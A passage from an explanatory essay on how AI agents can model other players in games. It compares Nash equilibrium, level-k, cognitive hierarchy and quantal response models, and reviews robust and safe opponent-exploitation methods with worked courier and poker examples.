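Monica and Gary's game also shows why an equilibrium can be a poor guide to action. If she follows one equilibrium and goes to the film, while he follows another and goes to the football, both get nothing. The safety guarantee fails here, and it fails even in zero-sum games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and sellers who each calculate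 one separately will probably end up unevenly spaced. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

Even finding one equilibrium can be impractical, since nobody knows an efficient method that works for all general-sum games. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong humans instead of finding an equilibrium. Their success shows that self-play can work well without a guarantee of finding one, at least in a game where the players have little to gain from coordinating.

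Repetition makes the problem much worse. Suppose the police keep arresting the two suspects from the prisoner's dilemma, and after each case there is a chance δ of another. Each suspect stays silent until the other confesses, and from then on always confesses. A suspect who expects this can compare the total years in prison:

Always staying silent: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

Confessing now: 0 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5δ/(1 − δ)

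Silence is better if δ is above 0.4, so cooperation is then an equilibrium. Confessing every time is also an equilibrium. If δ is high enough, there is also a lopsided equilibrium in which one suspect confesses in every third case and the other always stays silent. The first serves an average of 1.3 years per case and the second 4.7. The second accepts this because refusing would lead both to confess from then on and serve 5 years each per case.

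The *folk theorem* generalises this. If the players care enough about the future, almost any average outcome they could produce together can be an equilibrium, as long as each player does better than the worst the others could impose. An agent that buys from the same supplier every week therefore learns very little by assuming that the supplier is playing an equilibrium.

### Ways of choosing between equilibria

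Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people coordinate by looking for a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone. He asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Focal points can solve the coordination problem, but they depend on culture and habit, so an agent that relies on them needs some knowledge of psychology, which the equilibrium assumption was supposed to make unnecessary. Agents trained by self-play have a similar difficulty with human partners, who may not share the conventions the agents developed by playing with copies of themselves.

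Other theorists have tried to choose among equilibria by logic alone, using *refinements* that rule some out, such as Selten's trembling hand. Suppose two people each get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other person will choose A by accident, A is the better choice, so Selten's refinement rules out the equilibrium in which both choose B.

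Refinements are less decisive when both equilibria are sensible. In a variant of the previous section's stag hunt, a hunter left alone with the stag gets −2 instead of −1. Hunting the stag together is still better for both than hunting hares, so a rule called *payoff dominance* selects the stag. But hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 60% likely to hunt it too. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either should hunt hares, and a rival rule, *risk dominance*, selects that equilibrium. Refinements also do little to reduce the number of equilibria in repeated games. The version of the folk theorem that James Friedman proved in 1971 excludes threats the players would not carry out, yet many equilibria remain.

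Learning from experience gives a better reason to expect equilibrium play. Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, note that if learners who each seek a best response stop changing their strategies, they must have reached a Nash equilibrium. But they may never settle if their limitations leave no equilibrium. For example, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium when neither player can randomise. Provost and colleagues suspect that language models have a similar weakness, because they randomise too little.

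Nash equilibrium predicts beginners poorly in one-off games, but it is a better guide to how professional poker players behave. They study the output of equilibrium programs, as Li and colleagues point out, and bad habits cost them money. An agent that faces opponents like these in a two-player contest has good grounds to start from equilibrium. It has weaker grounds with someone who buys a car once in ten years, because that person gets little practice and may never find out what a better bargainer would have paid.

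## The case for modelling people's limits and errors

Someone who buys a car once in ten years will probably bargain badly, in much the same way as many other people. An agent that has measured how people usually depart from optimal play can prepare for their likely choices, so it should earn more than an agent that expects perfection or malice.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, measured this advantage in five sets of laboratory games. They calculated how much more a player would have earned by best responding to a model's forecast of the other players. Their model of limited reasoning, fitted each time to the other four sets, captured between 17% and 71% of the gain possible with a perfect forecast. Nash equilibrium captured between 3% and 39% in four of the sets. In the fifth, where equilibrium play involves randomising, a player who relied on the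 equilibrium forecast would have earned about 5% less than the real players did.

In an equilibrium, players best respond to what they expect of each other, and their expectations are correct. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, point out that models of bounded rationality usually drop only one of these assumptions. Level-k players best respond to mistaken expectations, while players in a quantal response equilibrium have correct expectations but make errors, and some other models drop both assumptions.

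### The guessing game

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked people in groups of 15 to 18 to each choose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average won 20 German marks, then about $13. Two-thirds of the average cannot be more than 66.7, so there is no good reason to guess higher than that. If everyone sees this, two-thirds of the average cannot be more than 44.4, and if everyone expects everyone else to see it, the limit falls to 29.6. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit towards 0, and everyone choosing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium.

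"Unraveling in Guessing Games" (Nagel, 1995) reports an experiment in which players chose numbers from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average won. In equilibrium everyone chooses 0, but none of the 67 players did so in the first round. Their average was 36.7, so the best guess was about 24.5, and anyone who chose 0 because they expected equilibrium play would have lost. Worst-case planning wouldn't have helped either, because any guess can lose to some combination of the other players' guesses.

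*Level-k reasoning* gives a better account of what people did. A level-0 player does not think about the others and picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general:

guess at level *k* = 50 × (2/3)^*k*

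This approaches 0 as *k* grows, but few people reason beyond level 2. Nagel found that almost half of the guesses were close to 33.3 or 22.2, with few in between, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond.

To use the model, an agent needs an estimate of how many players are at each level. Suppose that 20% are at level 0, 40% at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 10% at level 3. The average guess is then

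0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 33.3 + 0.3 × 22.2 + 0.1 × 14.8 = 31.5

and the agent should guess two-thirds of this, or 21. (In a group of 16, the agent's own guess would lower the average slightly, so 20.5 is a little better.) If the agent instead reasoned one step further than the most sophisticated players, it would guess 9.9 and lose to everyone at levels 2 and 3.

The estimate doesn't need to be precise. If half the players were at level 0 and half at level 1, the best guess would be 27.8, and if they were split between levels 1 and 2, it would be 18.5. A guess of 21 would be off by less than 7 points in either case, while a guess of 0 would be off by at least 18.5.

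### The cognitive hierarchy

It is odd that a level-2 player should forget that level-0 players exist. In Camerer and colleagues' *cognitive hierarchy*, each player still believes that everyone else does fewer steps of reasoning, but knows the relative numbers of those who do. The share of people who do *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the average number of steps τ:

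*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!

A player who does *k* steps believes that the share of others doing *h* steps is *f*(*h*) / (*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)), and best responds to that mixture. Camerer and colleagues suggest a τ of 1.5 for new games, though later estimates are lower. With this value, there are three one-step players for every two zero-step players. A two-step player therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7.

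| Steps of reasoning | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Guess under level-k | Guess under the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Under level-k, guesses approach 0 as players reason through more steps. In the cognitive hierarchy, they level off at about 22.3, because a player who reasons through many steps knows that most people stop early. The average guess is 33.5, and two-thirds of that is about 22.3, so the agent should also choose 22.3.

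The same model can explain mistakes in games that don't involve numbers on a scale. In one of Camerer and colleagues' examples, the first player has an option that pays more than the others whatever the second player does, and 92% of first players took it. Against that option, the second player gets 66 for choosing left and 31 for choosing right, yet 36% chose right. Right would have been the better choice if the first player had picked at random, averaging 52.75 compared with 45.5 for left. The players who chose right seem to have read their own payoffs carefully but ignored the first player's.

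### Quantal response equilibrium

Apart from those at level 0, players in the cognitive hierarchy never slip. The quantal response model, which produced the careless courier, allows for slips by everyone. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, give the usual "logit" form, in which the probability of an action *a* is

*P*(*a*) = *e*^(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ *e*^(λ*u*(*b*))

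Here *u*(*a*) is the payoff the player expects from *a*, λ is the precision, and the sum runs over all actions *b* the player could take. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses by this formula.

*Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) reports an experiment with a game that shows how this differs from Nash equilibrium. Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. If their choices match, Ann gets 16 and Bob gets 8. Otherwise the payoffs are reversed. Suppose Ann's prize for matching on heads rises to 40. In the Nash equilibrium, she still chooses heads exactly half the time, because Bob's payoffs haven't changed and only an even split keeps him indifferent between heads and tails. Bob reduces how often he chooses heads to 20% of the time.

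Most people would expect Ann to choose heads more often. If she does so with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*, her expected gain from heads over tails is 40*q* − 8, and his is 8 − 16*p*. The quantal response equilibrium is the pair of probabilities that satisfies both of these equations:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−λ(40*q* − 8)))

*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−λ(8 − 16*p*)))

With a precision of 0.25, Ann chooses heads about 72% of the time and Bob about 29%. An agent in Bob's place that played its Nash equilibrium strategy against her would earn 13.1 on average. If it had measured how often she chooses heads and always chose tails, it would earn 13.8.

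### Models with both kinds of limit

People may both stop reasoning early and make errors. *Quantal level-k*, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, has players at levels 0, 1 and 2. If *Q*(*s*; λ) is the quantal response to a strategy *s* at precision λ, the model is:

level 0: all actions equally likely

level 1: *Q*(level 0; λ₁)

level 2: *Q*(*Q*(level 0; μ); λ₂)

Level-2 players attribute a precision, μ, to level-1 players, which may differ from level-1 players' actual precision. The model has five parameters, which are three precisions, including μ, and the shares of players at levels 1 and 2. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison, the model generally predicted people's choices in one-off games better than models with only one kind of limit.

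Goeree and Holt's *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004) has no fixed number of levels. Instead, each further layer of reasoning is less reliable:

layer *k* = *Q*(layer *k* + 1; λ / *t*^*k*), with *t* greater than 1

Layer 0 is the player's own choice. If *t* is 2, the player chooses with precision λ, predicts the other person's choice using a precision of λ/2, and predicts what the other person expects using a precision of λ/4. After enough layers, the predictions are close to random.

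*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) shows that the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of a quantal response model in which players underestimate how precisely others choose. In its experiments, people made errors that depended on payoffs and, in some games, also underestimated others' precision in this way.

### Inferring goals and learning from human choices

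AI systems often have to work out what a person wants from what the person does, a task that researchers call *inverse reinforcement learning*. Designers commonly assume that the person is *noisily rational*, meaning that the person chooses by the logit formula. The system then applies the formula in reverse, using Bayes' rule:

*P*(goal given action) is proportional to *P*(goal) × *P*(action given goal)

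Suppose the agent awaiting its courier doesn't know whether the courier prefers mornings or afternoons, and considers both equally likely. The preferred time is worth 1 more to the courier, and the precision is 0.5, so the courier comes at the preferred time 62% of the time. After one morning visit, the agent puts the chance that the courier prefers mornings at 62%, and after three in a row at 82%. An agent that assumed perfect choices would be certain after one visit, and couldn't explain an afternoon visit the next day. Equilibrium models have the same weakness. In 82% of the 142 games that Wright and Leyton-Brown studied, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one player took.

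Chatbot developers often use the two-option version of the formula when training a model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If the assumption about errors is wrong, the system will treat people's errors as their wishes. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that their participants tended to choose whichever action was at the top of the screen. A system built on the assumption that errors are unbiased would overestimate how much people liked that action.

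Another approach is to train a neural network on records of human choices. The chess program Maia learned from millions of online games to predict the move that a player of a given strength would make, good or bad. A network like this can pick up habits that nobody has written into a formula, but it needs a lot of data and may do badly in situations unlike those it learned from. The formulas above have one to five parameters, and an agent can apply them to a game that nobody has played before.

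### The level-0 player

An obvious objection to level-k and cognitive hierarchy models is that the modeller has to assume how level-0 players behave. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that the usual assumption of random choice is often implausible, because hardly anyone would pick an action that always gives everybody a very low payoff. A wrong assumption about level-0 players also affects the predictions for every higher level. If level-0 players in the guessing game chose 100 instead of averaging 50, level-1 players would guess 66.7 and level-2 players 44.4.

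Nagel tested this by changing the target to half of the average in some groups and four-thirds of it in others. If people started from 100, everyone in the four-thirds game should have chosen 100, the highest number allowed. The median guess was 66, close to four-thirds of 50. So a starting point of 50 fits several versions of the game, although most real situations don't have such an obvious midpoint.

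For games in general, Wright and Leyton-Brown let level-0 players weigh simple features of each action, such as its worst payoff, its best payoff and how fair its outcomes are. A level-0 player who looks only at worst payoffs is a maximin player. None of these features requires thinking about what the other player wants. The version they recommend has four weights to estimate, and it improved the predictions of every model of step-by-step reasoning they combined it with. The agent still needs data to set the weights, so this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Noisy introspection avoids the problem because its deepest layers are almost random wherever the reasoning starts.

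### The units of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by 100 changes a logit prediction, although adding 100 to every payoff does not. If the agent recorded the courier's payoffs as 900 and 1,000 instead of 9 and 10, and kept the precision at 0.5, it would predict a mistake almost never instead of 38% of the time.

Part of the remedy is to convert all payoffs to the same unit before estimating a precision, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did with cents for their ten data sets. But the formula also implies that people become far more accurate when the stakes really are a hundred times higher, and that may not be true. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) cites several studies in which a single setting for the errors did poorly across different games or payoffs. An agent that has estimated people's precision from grocery orders therefore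 shouldn't assume that the same number applies when they sell a house.

### Models that can fit anything

Haile and colleagues' main result is more damaging. They proved that if the errors don't have to follow the logit form, a quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any single game, as long as people use every action at least occasionally. This is true even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

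For example, suppose the courier comes in the morning 90% of the time, although afternoons pay 1 more. A theorist can say that the courier overrates mornings by 1.5 on nine days out of ten and underrates them by 13.5 on the tenth. These errors average zero and produce exactly the observed behaviour. The theory can therefore explain why someone usually picks the worse option, but it could explain the opposite equally well.

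The logit form rules this out, because it never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. But it can still allow a very wide range of behaviour. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions in which, above a certain precision, the model predicts that players will almost never use one of them. It allows nearly any split between the other two, as long as a particular one is at least as common as the other, so a good fit in such a game is weak evidence for the model.

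One reply is to restrict the errors without choosing an exact formula. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) requires that every action has some chance of being chosen, that these chances change smoothly with payoffs, that an action becomes more likely when its expected payoff rises, and that better actions are more likely than worse ones. The courier who usually comes in the morning breaks the last requirement.

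Another reply, which Haile and colleagues themselves recommend, is to assume that errors follow the same pattern in several related games and test whether one pattern fits them all. Hoelzemann and colleagues did this with different payoffs in Ann and Bob's game. Under the usual assumptions, including logit errors and players who value money in proportion to its amount, the test rejected the model for 70% of participants. When the researchers instead estimated the errors and the value of money from the data, it rejected the model for only 30%. The test can detect behaviour that doesn't fit the model, since it rejected the model almost every time for simulated level-k players. The results therefore count against the logit formula more than against the idea that people make costly errors less often.

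An agent mostly needs its model of other players to predict behaviour in games it hasn't seen. *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game* (Goeree, Louis and Zhang, 2018) fitted four models to one game and used them to predict behaviour in five similar ones. Earlier experiments with that first game had supported the level-k model. But the best predictions for the new games came from models in which players know that others make errors, and know that others know it too. A designer who had looked only at the first game could easily have chosen the wrong model.

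### People who learn what the agent expects

Even a well-tested model can go out of date, because people learn. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. In the two-thirds game, the median guess in each group started between 28 and 35 and was 10 or less by the end, so an agent that kept guessing 25 would soon have been guessing far too high.

The change was fairly regular, however. In the later rounds, the most common guesses were about two steps below the previous round's average, or four-ninths of it. An agent that used this rule in the second round would have missed the target by 1 to 3.3 points in the four groups. It would have needed to model how people learn as well as how they first guess.

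People may also learn about the agent. If Ann notices that the agent in Bob's place always chooses tails, she can choose tails too, and the agent's payoff falls from an average of 13.8 to 8. Level-k forecasts fail once people believe them, as the newspaper's forecast of the penalty kick did. If people hear that the average guess will be 33, they will guess 22.

A quantal response equilibrium still holds after it is announced to the players, but only if the announcement doesn't make them more careful. Camerer and colleagues estimated more steps of reasoning in groups with unusual analytical skill or training, such as Caltech undergraduates and game theorists, so explaining a model to people might also change how they play. Such changes matter little to an agent that deals with each person once and keeps its forecasts private. An agent that sells to the same customers every week has to keep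 re-estimating its model, because the customers have as much opportunity to study the agent as it has to study them.

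## The case for mixing models and updating between them

An agent that has to keep re-estimating its model of other people can hold several models at once, shift its confidence between them as it watches the other actor, and rely on each only as far as the evidence and the stakes justify. In the courier example, each fixed assumption led to the highest earnings with one kind of courier and some loss with the other two. An agent that could work out which kind of courier it had would avoid most of those losses.

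### Updating beliefs about types

Albrecht and Stone call one version of this approach type-based reasoning. A *type* is a complete model of the other actor's behavior that gives the probability of each action after any history. An expert can write the types, or the agent can reuse models it learned from earlier counterparts. Picking the right type from a short list takes far fewer observations than learning a new model. The agent starts with a probability for each type and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every action it sees, just as it would to infer a person's goals.

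Suppose the agent thinks the courier has an 80% chance of being optimal, a 15% chance of being error-prone and a 5% chance of being hostile. With these beliefs, staffing the afternoon earns 5.4 on average, compared with 5 for the locker and 3.5 for staffing mainly the morning. So the agent staffs the afternoon, but the courier turns up in the morning.

| Type of courier | Probability before | Chance of a morning visit | Probability after |
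|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Error-prone | 15% | 38% | 53% |
| Hostile | 5% | 100% | 47% |

The agent should now rent the locker, because morning staffing would earn only 4.8 on average and afternoon staffing about 2. A hostile courier can do no harm when there is a locker, so it would come in the afternoon to collect the extra 1. If the courier comes in the morning again, it must be the error-prone type, and the agent switches to morning staffing. Within two deliveries, the agent has made the choices of an equilibrium planner, a worst-case planner and a planner that expects mistakes.

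The agent's certainty after the second visit is dangerous, though. A patient hostile courier could deliberately come in the morning while the agent has the locker, wait for the agent to staff the morning, and then come every afternoon. The agent would then earn 3 a day instead of 5. An error-prone courier has only about a 1 in 13,000 chance of choosing twenty afternoons in a row, but even after seeing this, the agent would still be sure its courier was error-prone. Its list of types didn't include a hostile courier who pretends to be careless, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

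It helps to give every type some small chance of doing anything. Albrecht and Stone describe a theorem that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993. If players best respond to their beliefs and give some probability to every event that could happen, their predictions come arbitrarily close to how the game will go, and their play converges to a Nash equilibrium. But the condition is hard to meet when the other player is learning too. Nachbar, and Foster and Young, later showed that in some games players cannot both predict correctly and play optimally given their predictions. In practice, a rough match may be enough. In one simulated pursuit game that Albrecht and Stone cite, an agent did well even though its list lacked the true types, as long as it included similar ones.

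The agent's actions also affect what it learns. When it staffs the morning, optimal and hostile couriers both come in the afternoon, so it cannot tell them apart. Staffing the afternoon would let it distinguish them, but it might earn nothing that day. An agent can include the value of such information when it compares actions, but Albrecht and Stone warn that an experiment may also change how the other actor behaves.

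### Restricted Nash response

Bayes' rule ignores how much the agent would lose if every model on its list were wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this loss in two-player limit hold'em. They recorded seven poker programs, typically for 5 million hands each, built a model of each one and computed an approximate best response to it. The response to one very weak program beat it by 2.17 small bets per hand, while a near-equilibrium program beat it by only 0.093. But the same response lost to the other six programs and to the near-equilibrium one, by between 0.305 and 0.701 small bets per hand. For comparison, folding every hand loses 0.75. The responses to the other six programs all lost to the weak one.

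Their alternative, *restricted Nash response*, suits an agent that has a decent model but doubts some of it. Suppose the agent knows an old version of a poker program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. It assumes that a hidden coin toss before each hand forces the opponent to follow the model with probability *p* and otherwise lets it play however it likes. The agent then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. If *p* is 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if *p* is 1, it is a best response to the model.

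Johanson and colleagues proved that, for every *p* above zero, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable than the agent's earns more against the model. They also found that the agent could become much less exploitable while giving up only a little of its winnings against the modelled opponent.

Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, tried the method with much less data (about 20,000 games per opponent) and *p* set to 0.75. Against Poki, a program that follows hand-written rules, their agent won 0.369 small bets per hand, compared with 0.059 for a near-equilibrium strategy that used the same simplified version of the game. Against a program that was itself close to equilibrium, the two strategies did about equally well. Ponsen and colleagues point out that *p* can vary from one decision to another, so that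 the agent relies on the model most where it has the most observations.

A simple version of the idea works for the courier. The agent puts weight *p* on the error-prone courier and the rest on the worst case:

Locker: 5

Afternoon staffing: 3.7*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*)

Morning staffing: 6.4*p* + 3 × (1 − *p*) = 3 + 3.4*p*

Morning staffing beats the locker once *p* exceeds 2/3.4, or about 0.59. Afternoon staffing never does, and randomising doesn't change the threshold. The agent put the chance of an error-prone courier at 53% after the first morning visit, so it rented the locker.

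The threshold depends on the stakes. If a hostile courier could also steal goods worth 20 under morning staffing but not with the locker, *p* would have to exceed 0.94. An agent that is 80% sure of its model should therefore rely on it in the first case but not in the second. Some robots similarly plan more cautiously around a person when they start to predict that person's movements badly.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

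With a fixed *p*, the agent accepts some risk from the first round. But Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) that in repeated two-player zero-sum games, an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without ever expecting to end up below the equilibrium payoff. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023).

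The method relies on *gifts*, which are mistakes that lose money even to an equilibrium player. The agent keeps a tally of them, starting at zero. In each round, it plays the strategy that does best against its model of the opponent, choosing only from strategies whose worst-case expected loss is no more than the tally. It then updates the tally by adding its expected payoff, given what the opponent did, and subtracting the equilibrium payoff. It uses expected rather than actual winnings because money won through a lucky card is not evidence that the opponent made a mistake.

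Suppose players of rock-paper-scissors can also forfeit, losing 1 point to their opponent. The agent chooses evenly at random among rock, paper and scissors until its opponent forfeits, which brings the agent's tally from 0 to 1. If it suspects that the opponent favours rock, it can now play paper. If the opponent plays rock, the tally rises to 2. At worst, the opponent plays scissors, the tally returns to 0, and the agent goes back to randomising with no overall loss.

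Ordinary rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts, however, so an agent that insists on complete safety can never take advantage of someone who always plays rock.

Jeary and Turrini adapted the method for agents that have only an approximate equilibrium strategy to start from, and promised that such an agent would be guaranteed at least as much as its starting strategy guarantees. They tested it on versions of Kuhn poker, in which each player holds a single card. In the version with four bet sizes, the agent won £0.58 a hand from an opponent that played at random, while the equilibrium strategy won £0.24. Against an opponent that played at random for 100 hands and then played a best response to the agent for 900, the agent roughly broke even, while the equilibrium strategy lost about £0.02 a hand. Against a near-equilibrium opponent, both lost £0.056 a hand, which is the usual disadvantage of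 playing first.

### Waiting for enough evidence

A method published in July 2026 lets the agent rely more on its model as evidence accumulates. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), the agent counts how often its opponent folds, calls or raises in each kind of situation. It puts a confidence interval around each frequency, and treats a habit as real only when the whole interval lies clearly outside the range around equilibrium play. Its model then uses the end of the interval closest to equilibrium, so the model tends to understate the habit. The agent computes restricted responses for several values of *p*. Before playing one, it calculates the most any opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds a set budget.

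They tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, against 24 scripted opponents. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the rest deviated slightly from equilibrium almost everywhere. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the budget was 0.15 chips per hand.

| Strategy | Average gain over equilibrium play, late in the match | Largest possible expected loss |
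|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the estimated model in half of all hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Equilibrium until test bets prove profitable, then best response | 0.034 | not calculated |

The budget barely reduced the agent's winnings. Playing a best response half the time earned slightly more but left the agent open to losses almost fourteen times as large. The budget also protected the agent from an opponent that feigned weakness and then switched to the most damaging play. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

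But the agent gained less than a fifth of what it could have with perfect knowledge, mainly because it learned slowly. Of the 12 opponents with small, widespread errors, it found something to exploit in only one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about a thousand observations to confirm that someone does something 28% of the time when equilibrium play would be 10%. Large mistakes can also be hard to confirm if they occur in situations that rarely come up. In a bigger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a player who knew about them, but the agent gained nothing from any of them in 800 hands. Few shoppers or couriers will deal with an agent that many times, so it would have to pool its observations of many people and assume that the next one resembles them.

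An agent can learn faster if it has already practised on many opponents. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network on 50 artificial Leduc opponents, first to predict their actions and then to exploit them. Against 12 new opponents built in the same way, the network gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play. Much of this came from a gain of 0.821 against one wildly aggressive opponent, and the average against the other 11 was about 0.04. The network did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12. The largest shortfall, 0.171, was against a player who called slightly too often, and Caen and colleagues suspect the network bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. It also did 0.05 worse against an equilibrium opponent. The network has no budget like Li and Huang's, so nothing limits what a deceptive opponent could take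 from it.

Even a strict budget relies on calculations that are feasible only in small games. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that the usual safety standard is too demanding for larger games, because exact solutions are too hard to compute and so even strategies that don't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable.

### Games that are not zero-sum

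Most of these guarantees hold only in two-player zero-sum games. In other games an agent can still protect its security level, but that level may be low. Suppose Monica and Gary are choosing between a film and a football match. If Gary goes to the football every week whatever Monica does, an adaptive Monica will conclude that he is stubborn and join him. She then gets 1 and he gets 2. Gary has gained by pretending to be stubborn, and he has more reason to pretend the better Monica is at adapting. Monica would still pass a safety check, because her payoff of 1 is above her security level of two-thirds.

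In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini extend the restricted-response idea to two-player general-sum normal form games. Their agent uses separate numbers for its confidence in a prediction and the risk it will tolerate.

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a solution that needs no prediction from past play and also covers games with more than two players. In the version for an agent choosing its own strategy, the agent best responds to a mixture of two behaviors. Each other player does the most harmful thing it can to the agent with probability ε, and otherwise plays a best response. In a two-player game, an ε of 0 gives a Nash equilibrium and an ε of 1 gives maximin for the agent. In Ganzfried's account, the unpredictable players may value the outcomes differently than the agent thinks or be following another equilibrium, so they need not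 be foolish or malicious.

A safe equilibrium always exists, but for ε below 1, finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took less than a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, but nearly eight minutes for three players with five each.

A safe equilibrium strategy can differ from both the Nash and maximin strategies. In one of Ganzfried's examples, a guard chooses which of three targets to defend. The guard's Nash strategy covers them 31%, 47% and 22% of the time, and remains a safe equilibrium strategy until ε reaches 0.31. Maximin covers them 61%, 1% and 37% of the time, and becomes the safe equilibrium strategy at 0.57. Between those values of ε, the safe equilibrium strategy covers the targets 44%, 37% and 19% of the time.

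In the courier example, the safe equilibrium is to staff the afternoon if ε is below one-sixth and to rent the locker if it is higher. The agent never staffs the morning, because neither a self-interested courier nor a hostile one would reward it for that. Ganzfried suggests replacing the worst-case part with a model of the other player when a model is available. If the agent puts weight *p* on the error-prone courier and the rest on a self-interested one, it should staff the afternoon when *p* is below about 0.44, rent the locker between 0.44 and 0.59, and staff the morning above that.

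Safe equilibrium can still leave an agent with several equilibria to choose from. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. The agent should always swerve when ε is above 0.1, but below 0.1 there are safe equilibria in which it always swerves, always drives straight, or swerves 90% of the time.

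The agent also has to estimate ε, and a wrong estimate can lead to a large loss. Suppose it thinks the other driver will swerve unless hostile, and puts the chance of hostility at 5%. It drives straight, expecting to earn 0.45 on average. If the true chance is 20%, it will lose 1.2 on average, while it would have lost only 0.2 by swerving.

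## Which model best predicts people's choices in one-off games

An agent that mixes models needs a starting weight for each one. Sensible weights depend on how people play a game the first time, before they have learned from the results.

Wright and Leyton-Brown combined ten published sets of experiments, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They compared five models: level-k, cognitive hierarchy, quantal response equilibrium, noisy introspection and quantal level-k. A flexible model can fit old data well and still predict badly, so they split the games at random into ten parts, fitted each model to nine parts and scored its predictions on the tenth. They tested on each part in turn, then repeated this with nine more random splits. A model's rank on the unseen games matched its rank on the games used to fit it only 45% of the time.

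A model's score was the probability it gave to the choices people actually made. Nash equilibrium would have scored zero, since it often rules out actions that somebody took. To avoid this, Wright and Leyton-Brown added a probability that players choose at random, and estimated it from the data too.

Quantal level-k, in which people both stop reasoning early and make errors, predicted best overall. It made the observed choices about 10^109 times as likely as random guessing did, compared with about 10^90 times for the cognitive hierarchy. These factors are large because small advantages multiply across choices. Giving each observed choice 20% more probability than random guessing yields a factor of 10^109 after about 1,400 choices, roughly the number in one test part. Models with only errors beat models with only limited reasoning on some data sets and lost on others, which suggests that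 errors and limited reasoning are separate features of how people play.

Equilibrium predicted people's choices badly, even with adjustments that favoured it. Its predictions were most accurate when mixed with random choice, with well over half the weight on random choice. Wright and Leyton-Brown also tested it using whichever equilibrium best fitted the test data, which no real forecaster could do, and it still predicted significantly worse than quantal level-k on all but four data sets. One of those four came from finance and accounting students near the end of their degrees. In another, the experimenters had chosen half of the games because equilibrium predicted them well.

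### How many steps people reason

Camerer and colleagues suggested using an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning when applying the cognitive hierarchy model to new games. When Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted the model to all their data, the average was almost certainly between 0.70 and 0.76. At an average of 0.73, the model implies that 17% of players do more than one step, 35% do one step and 48% do not reason about the other player at all, compared with 22% who do no reasoning at an average of 1.5.

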